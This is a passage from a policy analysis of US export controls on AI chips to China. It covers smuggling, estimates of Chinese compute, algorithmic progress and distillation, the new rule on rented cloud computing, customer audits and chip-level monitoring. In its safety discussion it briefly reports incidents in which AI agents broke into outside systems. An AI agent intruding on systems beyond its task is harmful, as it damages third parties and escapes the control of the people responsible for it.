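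But Britain could set Denmark's ration from its pre-war imports, whereas AI chips have no normal year to use as a baseline. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, more than in the whole of 2024. Some were presumably going on to China, but Malaysia was also building data centres very quickly. A quota based on 2024 would have blocked much of that construction, and a generous one would have left room for smugglers. Even the prospect of tighter controls is expensive for Malaysia. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, quotes bankers as saying about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. BIS's new licence requirement for five countries is the closest test so far, but it began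 only in November 2026.

The total chip trade with China has fallen much further than seizures of about 2 per cent can explain, as the Confederacy's trade did under the Union blockade. Nvidia says China provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue before the rules tightened in 2023, and China has about 10 per cent of the compute built since 2022, even counting its own chips. Most companies that would have sold to China stopped, or sold the slower models that the rules allowed. The blockades also suggest that a government can still get what it needs most urgently, and the universities with defence ties fit that pattern. A weapons laboratory that needs a few hundred chips can almost certainly get them.

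Nobody could have predicted the size of the leak from any of this. Blockade runners carried about 4 per cent of pre-war cotton exports in their best year, whereas Germany's imports in 1917 were still roughly 40 per cent of their pre-war level. Smuggled chips' share of China's computing power is closer to the German figure, but only by coincidence, because the German figure measures a year's trade and the chip share measures an accumulated stock. Chips last for years, so nearly all those smuggled in during 2024 were presumably still running at the end of 2025, alongside three times as much computing power from 2025. The smuggled share can therefore keep rising even if smuggling does not.

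Chips, unlike rifles, also need a building, a large supply of electricity and technical support, but this has not helped enforcement much because the buyers are in China, where owning the chips is legal and there is no need to hide them. Buyers can manage without Nvidia's support. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent Chinese repair shops salvaging components from dead boards and modifying chips by hand. The need for a data centre is more of an obstacle in the countries along the smuggling route, where a front company has to look as if it has one, which is presumably why someone built dummy servers.

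The largest difference from past blockades is that a rival can use a chip without importing it. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) collects press reports of Chinese engineers who carried their data to Malaysia and trained a model on servers there. No chips entered China, so none of the smuggling estimates include the chips in those servers.

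## Does withholding chips hold a rival back when some get through?

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting both the chips they own and those they rent abroad. It gave a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 1.8 and 4.8 million. Its writer Nick Corvino separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve the models it has, and also got roughly 2.8 million.

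| Source of China's compute, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |

About 1.8 million of these H100-equivalents are inside China. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that gives a national total of 1.59 million petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is 10^15 operations). If those are 16-bit operations, the total equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is close to 1.8 million, though the officials may have counted differently.

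Epoch AI puts the United States' share at 72 per cent, or roughly 14 million of a world stock of about 20 million. That is eight times the stock inside China, or five times what Chinese developers can use if rented chips are counted. Published ratios vary for similar reasons. Dan Wang's *America and China*, in Freedom Frequency, gives about seven to one, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) gives nine to one. An older projection in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gave only three to one, because it counted chips rather than speed and most of China's were slow H20s and Huawei processors.

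### Why China doesn't simply make its own

Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and about half a dozen smaller designers made the rest. They are mainly short of memory. SMIC, China's leading foundry, can make plenty of logic dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that less than half of SMIC's advanced capacity would yield millions of Huawei's Ascend dies a month. But an AI chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the Chinese manufacturer CXMT has only begun to mass-produce them.

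Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It expects about 240,000 to use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, 430,000 to use Samsung memory from a stockpile and from smuggling in 2025, and 80,000 to use memory smuggled since. The other 750,000 would use ordinary, slower memory. Huawei designed these chips to read users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and saves the scarce fast memory for chips that write the answers, where memory speed matters more.

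Together these chips total about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. Chinese firms bought more than ten million stacks of foreign memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese memory, its output in 2028 would be about a million H100-equivalents, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Smuggling ten times as much memory as China makes would cost over $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

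Even Chinese-made chips relied heavily on leaks in the controls. Huawei's best chip of 2025 had logic dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that TSMC shipped over two million Ascend dies to Huawei's shell companies after the controls began. If the controls had stopped these shipments too, China would have had far fewer than 904,000 H100-equivalents of its own.

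Chinese chipmakers have nonetheless taken much of their home market. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of it before the controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put its share at 50 per cent in May 2025. Huang was then lobbying against the controls and had reason to stress the loss, but by ChinaTalk's figures Chinese-made chips also provide half of the compute inside China. Chinese chipmakers' share of new lawful sales has probably risen well past half since then, given how few H200s have entered the country. They gained this share largely because Nvidia had to withdraw. Over 90 per cent of the 130 language models in Blablová and Rahman's data, released between 2017 and 2024, were trained on Western chips. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not finish a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

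Later reports are more favorable to Huawei. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and starting to train new ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

### How far behind the models are

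The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number for each model. By that measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Anyone can download open-weight models, and the strongest of them are Chinese. In a narrower comparison covering January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones.

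The gap between American and Chinese models changes with individual releases. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). By November Wang put the American lead at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. US government testers had earlier judged that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind and that the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap.

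A lag of several months is consistent with the small percentages in other reports, which make the gap sound trivial. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gives 2.7 per cent, from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. The open-weight models' four-month lag amounted to 8 points on the Epoch index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores 152, so it could equally well have been reported as a gap of 5 per cent. Months are easier to interpret, because a percentage means little on a scale whose zero is arbitrary.

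Researchers agree that compute accounts for part of the lag, but the analyses here contain no estimate of how much. Ahmed attributes the lag to export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on copying American models. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan cited limited funding as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Even if a Chinese start-up could lawfully buy any chip, it could not afford as many as OpenAI.

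How a country distributes its chips matters too. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15 per cent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 per cent, and DeepSeek's at barely 1 per cent. If the Chinese government gathered 10 per cent of the world's compute into a single project, as it imagines, that project could rival OpenAI despite China's chip shortage. CSIS also argues that China needs only one laboratory with enough chips. In 2025, however, Blablová and Rahman found China's chips still scattered among dozens of developers.

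### Needing less compute

A chip shortage hurts less if each model needs fewer chips. Developers keep finding better training data, model designs and training procedures, so reaching a given level of ability takes fewer operations every year. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published that December by the company's chief science officer. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), adds that this figure includes the later stages of training, though one reply points out that the very largest models may have used more.

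A Chinese company could do such a run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. At a third of peak speed, it could do 10^26 operations in about six weeks. Huawei's software would probably make it slower, but even at a tenth of peak speed the run would take less than five months. The centre could not also run the many experiments a developer needs to learn which model is worth training. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

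Ho and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold a year. They used a statistical model to put many tests on one scale, so they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then combined the scores with data on training compute to separate progress due to larger training runs from progress due to better methods.

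An earlier paper found a rate of about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023. At the other extreme, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute followers need to match an ability someone else has already reached falls 16 to 60 times a year. A commenter on the LessWrong version objects that this result relies on a few models, such as xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Followers who matched those models with less compute would therefore seem to have made more progress than they had. Sixfold a year is the safer figure for the best developers, and followers may do somewhat better.

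Suppose the leader trains its best model with 10^26 operations and its rival can afford only 10^25, a tenfold disadvantage. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, the rival can match the leader's present model after t years, where 6^t = 10:

t = ln 10 / ln 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months

The rival would need 25 months to match what the leader can do today if methods improved threefold a year, and under seven months if they improved sixtyfold. But the leader can use better methods too. In 15 months its 10^26 operations will do what 10^27 would do today, and the rival will again be 15 months behind. The rival's tenfold disadvantage lasts as long as both sides improve equally. It shrinks only if the rival improves faster or gets more compute, and it would grow if the leader kept its best methods secret.

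Both sides are also adding chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth in the computing power sold each quarter at about 2.5 times a year. If training runs grow at that rate and methods improve sixfold, effective compute (operations multiplied by how much each one achieves) grows 15-fold a year. The general formula for the delay is

delay = ln R / ln G

where R is the leader's advantage in compute and G is the yearly growth in effective compute. With R = 10 and G = 15, the delay is ten months. Faster progress shortens the delay without giving the rival any more of the leader's strength at a given moment.

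The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of each kind of leak. The table below divides the American total of 14.4 million H100-equivalents by the total China would have had without certain sources.

| China's compute, by what it includes | H100-equivalents | American advantage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.8 million | 5 times | 7 months |
| No smuggled chips | 2.4 million | 6 times | 8 months |
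| No rented chips | 1.8 million | 8 times | 9 months |
| Neither | 1.4 million | 11 times | 10 months |
| Chinese-made chips only | 0.9 million | 16 times | 12 months |

This crude model assumes that the size of training runs is proportional to each country's total compute, and that only compute and shared methods affect the result. Still, its first line matches the average lag on the Epoch index, so compute could account for the whole gap. The match may also be a coincidence, if China's lack of money widens the gap as much as its copying of American models narrows it.

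The delay in the last column changes slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the advantage. Stopping all the smuggling would have added less than a month, and a perfect embargo on foreign chips would have added about five months. So leakage has shortened the American lead only a little, and perfect enforcement would not have made that lead very long. But the number of models a country can run at once is directly proportional to its chips. Without smuggled chips, China would have a sixth less computing power to run AI for its companies, police and army.

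By this measure, decisions about legal exports matter more than smuggling. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if it banned all exports and nobody smuggled, but less than four times as much if it let Nvidia sell the B30A, a cut-down version of its Blackwell chip. If those ratios lasted, the formula would give leads of about fifteen months and six months. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

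### Learning from stronger models

A developer short of chips can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. It sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and adjusts its own model to produce similar answers. The weaker model then skips much of the trial and error that went into training the stronger one.

Distillation takes very little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about six operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 6 × 10^20 operations to learn from a million answers of a thousand tokens each. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of a 10^26 run. The developer still needs a large run to train a good general model first, but distillation can replace much of the compute-intensive work that follows.

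American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, though analysts told Fortune that this was not the only explanation for Chinese progress. Chinese developers have also reduced the computation their models need. Chan's testimony describes their work on attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the earlier ones. Long texts require a lot of computation because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Sparse attention compares only selected tokens, and linear attention keeps a running summary, so that computation grows in proportion to the length.

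Chip controls don't stop distillation, because the model being copied runs on American chips owned by American companies. Those companies can refuse accounts or look for customers who ask suspiciously systematic questions, and Ahmed counts such a crackdown among the causes of China's present difficulties. A developer that mostly imitates will tend to stay behind its source, but perhaps only a little. Parrack thinks the lead in models is illusory if a rival can take most of it overnight by distilling models or stealing weights and trade secrets, and notes that American companies are not on course to be secure against a foreign state.

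### Does the delay make anyone safer?

A government might withhold chips simply to stay ahead, but many supporters of chip controls also argue that they make AI less dangerous. In their view, a country with a secure lead can slow down and test its models instead of hurrying to keep ahead of a close rival.

In the most careful version of this argument, Parrack says that a few months' lead in models is too little to rely on, but a lead in compute lasts for years. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, half of which it uses for research. The United States could match that research with half a unit and have 8.5 left, 17 times as much as China has for everything else. It could therefore cap the compute its companies use for research, put more into safety and security, and still have many more AI systems at work in its economy and armed forces. Slowing down might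 not even delay the companies overall. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and that more caution could have prevented some of these setbacks.

The argument depends on someone using the lead to be more cautious, and there isn't much sign that the chip controls have led anyone to do so. They had been in force for nearly four years when technology leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, and by Parrack's account those leaders were prompted by a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed that companies set common limits on their models' capabilities and not pass a limit until they can understand and monitor what the models do, an idea Kaplan welcomed. Such a limit is easier to accept when a Chinese competitor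 is seven months behind than when it is seven days behind. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are much closer to one another than to any Chinese company, so withholding chips from China relieves only part of the pressure to hurry.

A second safety benefit would come from slowing dangerous uses of AI in China itself. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic warns that if the United States fails to keep its advantage, authoritarian governments could write the rules for AI and automate repression on a large scale. Anthropic would gain commercially if Chinese rivals had fewer chips, but its argument about scale is sound, because watching a billion people with AI takes a great many chips and a shortage would limit such surveillance.

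A chip shortage does much less to limit uses that need few chips. By the figures given earlier for a 100-billion-parameter model, a thousand H100s at a tenth of peak speed could generate about 40 million thousand-token answers a day, more than enough for a hacking campaign or a weapons laboratory. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their best models, including Kimi K3, so keeping chips out of China does not limit what people elsewhere with suitable chips can do with them.

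Critics argue that denial makes the competition worse. Their best-supported worry is that it encourages Chinese self-sufficiency. Epoch AI says the controls push Chinese developers onto Ascend chips, where they find faults that Huawei can then fix, much as Nvidia's customers helped improve its software for years. Each improvement leaves the United States with less that it could later threaten to withhold. But China wanted its own chips well before 2022. Its 2017 national AI plan called hardware a weakness, and Huawei released its Ascend 910A chip in 2019. A second IFP analysis argues that selling H200s would probably do little to slow China's effort. The controls have probably sped up that effort by giving Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, but so far the effort has lost more from the controls, in machines and memory, than it has gained.

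That balance may shift as Chinese factories grow. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. It would still be far behind Nvidia, but that one year's output would be about as much computing power as the whole United States had at the end of 2025. Denial preserves the ratio between rivals, which matters if the danger is one country being stronger than another. It only postpones the danger of anyone at all having a model that can, say, help to design a virus, because that depends on the absolute amount of computing power.

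Scarcity also rewards developers for finding ways to use fewer chips, and their published methods help everyone. backslashN points out that this undermines international agreements that would rely on watching large data centres, since dangerous training might soon fit into centres too small to monitor. The controls are only partly responsible, because American companies have plenty of chips and still have strong reasons to use them efficiently, as Kaplan's figures show.

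There is less evidence that denial has made the two governments race harder or trust each other less. Anthropic's essay does show how the case for controls can become a case for speed, since a public that has heard that democracies must lead will not readily accept a pause. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds Chinese developers racing along other lines of progress, partly because of industry constraints and partly because Beijing wants them to. CSIS predicts that a China under pressure will hide what it has, for instance by putting data centres inside aluminium smelters whose electricity use would disguise them, and that the United States might learn of a Chinese breakthrough one or two years late. If so, denial would make any later agreement to limit AI harder to verify. Horinger partly eases this concern, since Epoch AI could estimate its capacity from satellite images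 and company disclosures, but Huawei was not trying to hide it.

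## Can access to rented computing be controlled more precisely than sales?

A company that rents computing power never holds the chips. It sends its data and programs over the network to a cloud provider, a firm that runs data centres and sells time on them, and downloads the results. The provider knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer uses and for how many hours, and it can stop the service at any moment. A firm that sells chips outright usually loses sight of them on delivery. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls it nearly impossible to verify who uses American chips in China, or for what. An exporter also cannot make Chinese cloud companies check their own customers.

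The provider's advantage ends when the customer downloads a finished model. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up a terabyte or two, which fits on one disk, and the customer can run them on any suitable chips. Closing the account stops future work on the provider's machines but not use of the downloaded model. The provider also earns revenue from the customers it would have to monitor, which may make it reluctant to act against them.

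### How much China rents, and where

Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent from foreign providers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is the total from press reports of particular deals. For the upper figure, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left 16 million, and excluding capacity set aside for American AI developers left 11 million. King judged about 9 million of those to be commercially available. Chinese companies would rent that much only if they outbid everyone else for every available chip, so King thinks the truth is probably near the bottom of the range. Even 670,000 would match Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling.

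ChinaTalk counted about a million chips. Corvino separately estimated how many chips Chinese developers need, and subtracting the chips inside China from his estimate gives the same figure. Corvino and Zakaria did not compare numbers until both had finished, though Corvino acknowledges that they could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Much of this renting happens in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, have trained language models on Nvidia chips there, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity on five- to seven-year contracts. Megaspeed built data centres in the region with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. In December 2025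 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Carnegie also identifies at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

All this was legal. King says a Chinese company could reportedly get a licence to buy at most 75,000 H200s, but could rent any number of the faster Blackwell chips. As far as King knows, providers do not tell the US government how much they rent to Chinese customers, if they keep track at all. In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report large training runs, but ChinaTalk still said Washington could not know how much Chinese customers were renting because there were no such rules.

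### Section 744.24

American export law applies to goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands abroad. In 2009 BIS advised that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), finds that the rule of November 2026 considerably narrows that position but does not fully reverse it.

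BIS did this by regulating the chips in the data centre instead of the service. Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The knowledge test works as it does for sales, so Nvidia has to ask a Malaysian data centre who its customers are, and the data centre has to find out who owns them. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers brokers, so a data centre cannot avoid it by selling capacity to a middleman who resells it to a Chinese firm.

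A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, whether in a single data centre or across several linked ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If each site were counted separately, an operator could stay under the threshold by putting 700 H100s in each of ten neighbouring buildings and running them as one machine.

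Section 744.24 also applies to chips after delivery. If a data centre's chips were bought to serve Malaysian banks and its present owner later rents them to Tencent, the change of use itself requires a licence, even if that owner had no part in the original purchase. BIS removed the usual allowance for foreign-made products that contain only a little American technology, so putting the chips in a server built abroad does not exempt them.

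A data centre that was already serving such customers above the threshold has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. Otherwise it must stop or "face future export restrictions". Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan total 600 million TPP, fifty times the threshold. If that service had begun before the rule appeared, the provider would have to apply for a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case.

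The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". A provider that rented to Chinese companies in 2025 can argue that it relied on BIS's published opinions. The firm also suggests that industry comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. It is unclear, for instance, how the threshold applies to a data centre that has ten unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes a total provided to "companies". If the threshold applies to each tenant, none exceeds it, but if it applies to their combined total, the data centre is at more than five times the threshold.

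The penalty for existing services, a ban on future chip deliveries, also deters some providers more than others. A provider that plans to expand cannot risk losing access to Nvidia's next generation of chips, but one that has all the chips it wants, and a Chinese customer paying for them until 2031, has much less to fear.

### What 12 million TPP allows

The threshold equals about 758 H100s, at a TPP of 15,824 each, or 300 B200s, at 40,000 each. Three hundred B200s is about four of the large racks in which Nvidia sells Blackwell chips.

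Dividing by 16 converts the threshold into speed on 16-bit numbers:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. If the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, which is a reasonable assumption for a well-run training job, the work done is

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training on 8-bit numbers would roughly double that. Kaplan's ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, 10^26 operations, is about forty times as high. A developer that stayed just below the threshold would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations and about thirteen months to do 10^25.

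The threshold therefore keeps a Chinese company from training a frontier model at a single foreign site without a licence, but it still allows much else. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, which impressed American developers at the end of 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s. A cluster just under the threshold could complete that run in five months. Distillation takes far less computing. Training on a million of a stronger model's answers, as in the earlier example, would take the same cluster half an hour.

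BIS chose to limit how many chips a customer can use at once, but not for how long. A customer can keep 700 H100s for six years without anyone needing a licence. A limit on total operations would match the size of training runs more closely, but the provider would have to keep a running total for each customer, whereas it can check a capacity limit by looking at the contract.

### Counting a customer's work

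Such an account would not be hard to keep. The work a customer has done is

total operations = peak speed × utilisation × time × number of chips

where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Suppose a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days. The provider knows the number of chips and the time from its bills, and the peak speed from Nvidia's specifications. At 40 per cent utilisation the customer has done about 4 × 10^24 operations. If the provider has no idea of the utilisation it can assume 100 per cent, which gives a ceiling of 10^25. It can narrow the estimate by measuring the electricity the servers draw. None of this involves reading the customer's data or programs.

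Someone also has to check the provider. Avellar and Grunewald propose compute provisioning audits, in which an auditor examines how much capacity a cloud provider has supplied to each customer. The auditor can partly check the provider's figures against its total capacity. Ten thousand chips have 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the provider must have sold those hours, used them itself or left them idle. If it reports that a third of the chips stood idle, but the building used as much electricity as it would with every chip running, the auditor has a reason to ask more questions.

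Identifying the customer is harder. Avellar and Grunewald's enhanced customer checks use specialised software to search company filings for hidden links to restricted owners. They designed the checks mainly for chip exporters, but expected cloud providers to need similar ones if export rules came to cover their business, as section 744.24 now does. They also rate how much each method can be expected to achieve.

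| Check | What it can establish | Effectiveness | Main weakness when applied to renting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced customer checks | Who owns the customer | Medium | Happens once, before the sale |
| Audits of those checks | Whether the seller carried them out properly | Medium | Cannot find an owner the filings conceal |
| Line-of-business cross-checks | Whether the declared use suits the customer's business | Low | A technology company can plausibly declare almost any use |
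| Compute provisioning audits | How much capacity each customer received | Medium | Needs access to the provider's records |

Only the last of these methods is new, and no provider has to undergo such an audit yet. Counting the chips also doesn't show what they are computing, which the provider can learn only by examining the work itself.

### Splitting the work and hiding the customer

A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated providers. Each provider would be under the threshold and unaware of the others, and the rule on linked data centres would be hard to apply if only the customer's own software linked them.

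The threshold will restrict a single large training run more than it restricts inference and some later training, which are easier to split among sites below the threshold. In a large run the chips constantly exchange updates to the model, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. Researchers have trained models across distant sites by exchanging updates less often, but doing 10^26 operations in 90 days this way would take more than forty sites, each just below the threshold. Inference, or answering users' questions, splits up easily because each question can go to a different site. So does generating the practice answers that developers use in the later stages of training.

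However, Chinese companies could not replace what they now rent by splitting their orders among data centres to stay below the threshold. If the threshold applies to each data centre's total Chinese business, a million H100-equivalents would have to be spread across more than 1,300 data centres. There are unlikely to be that many unconnected data centres outside China with advanced chips to spare. A company that wants tens of thousands of chips would therefore have to get a licence or use a false identity.

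False identities are easy to set up. A front company in Singapore with a local director and no Chinese name in its filings can rent computing for a developer in Hangzhou, and the checks in the table would often miss it. Front companies can also buy chips, but one that rents has to keep up the deception for longer. Somebody has to pay the bill every month, and engineers have to log in from somewhere and ask for help when servers fail, any of which can expose the arrangement. A renter also loses more when it is discovered. A tenant exposed six months into a five-year contract loses the other fifty-four months, while a buyer exposed six months after a chip delivery keeps hardware that will run for years.

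Cutting off a customer's access helps much less against a short job. A front company that needs a large cluster for 90 days can finish its run and copy the model before any investigation is under way, so checking customers before they start matters more for training than for a service that runs continuously.

A dishonest provider is a bigger problem than a dishonest customer because the provider keeps the records. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, the company suspected of diverting chips, is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to them. A company that rents computing to Chinese customers can use that business to explain why it buys more chips than its own country needs, which makes missing chips harder to notice. Washington could put more trust in figures from an American cloud company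 in Malaysia because it could compel the parent company to produce its records.

### Data centres in the United States

Section 744.24 depends on an export, so it covers only data centres abroad. A chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia isn't exported, so a Chinese company can still rent time on it. Carnegie had explained in May why BIS's authority doesn't extend to domestic data centres. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so most of the supply remains outside the rule.

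The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced in 2025, is partly meant to close this gap. It would let BIS control remote access to restricted technology as it controls exports, which would also protect section 744.24 against the argument that renting is not an export. The House had passed the act but the Senate had not when the Associated Press reported on the new rule (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Senators had their own proposals, including one that would let Congress review licences for selling advanced chips to China. If the act became law, BIS would still have to write the rules.

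Chinese companies that lose their capacity in Malaysia might move to American data centres, if providers there will accept them. That would run counter to the aim of keeping them away from American chips, but it would arguably make it easier to find out what they use the chips for. An American provider has to answer a subpoena, and if the government objected to one customer's work, it could have the service stopped the same day.

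### Who is renting, and what for

Section 744.24 is mostly another form of denial. Whether a data centre needs a licence depends on where its customers have their headquarters and how many chips they use. It would need one to serve a Chinese hospital group training a model to read X-rays on 800 H100s, but not to serve an American company doing something much more dangerous with 80,000. The final sanction is also denial, since a provider that breaks the rule could lose its supply of chips.

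BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show people, because it thinks they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption will test how well providers can enforce a condition on use. Alibaba, an online retailer, and ByteDance, a social media company, also train language models, and the same chips could rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon. A provider would have to keep the two jobs on separate machines or look closely enough at the work to tell them apart. Morrison Foerster also notes that it is unclear how the exemption fits with the 90-day deadline for existing services.

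Through licences, BIS could use the rest of the rule to control how rented computing is used. It might let the Japanese provider keep serving Tencent on condition that it reports the operations used each month, admits auditors and ends the service if Tencent does work for the Chinese army. No seller of H200s to China could enforce terms like these. But BIS has promised only to consider each case, and it may not be eager to administer the rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by TechSpot, that this showed the Commerce Department had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". Inquisitr relays a report that the commerce secretary,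 Howard Lutnick, feared the rule would increase trade tensions with China.

Carnegie argues for leaving cloud access open because it lets the United States observe Chinese developers and gives it leverage over them. Both benefits depend on the customers staying. If BIS refuses nearly every licence, they will turn to Huawei's chips, smugglers and front companies, and the United States will lose the one form of foreign computing it could monitor and shut off. But nobody has been monitoring it, which weakens the argument. When King tried to measure how much computing Chinese customers rent, after several years of open access, the highest plausible figure was thirteen times the lowest.

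Refusing licences would slightly increase the American lead in computing power. By the formula used earlier, losing all its rented chips would put China about nine months behind the United States instead of seven. A rule requiring every large provider to identify its customers and report their usage would not take away any of that computing power, but it would let the American government see who was using it. The government needs to know this before it can set conditions on anyone.

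## Can the chips themselves enforce conditions?

A cloud provider can count a customer's chip-hours because the chips stay in its own building. A company that sells chips outright has only the chips at the buyer's site, so some engineers want to build part of the monitoring into them. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function of a chip or its firmware (the built-in software that starts the chip and runs its basic operations) that reports on the chip or limits what it can do. Engineers have built the mechanisms that only report, but they have not built most of those that limit a chip.

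| Mechanism | What a supplier could enforce | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A buyer cannot pass off a dummy as a licensed chip | In use |
| Delay-based location check | The chip stays in an approved region | Prototype on the H100; Nvidia offers a related tool |
| Metering | The owner does no more than an agreed amount of work | Ordinary counters exist, but no tamper-resistant meter |
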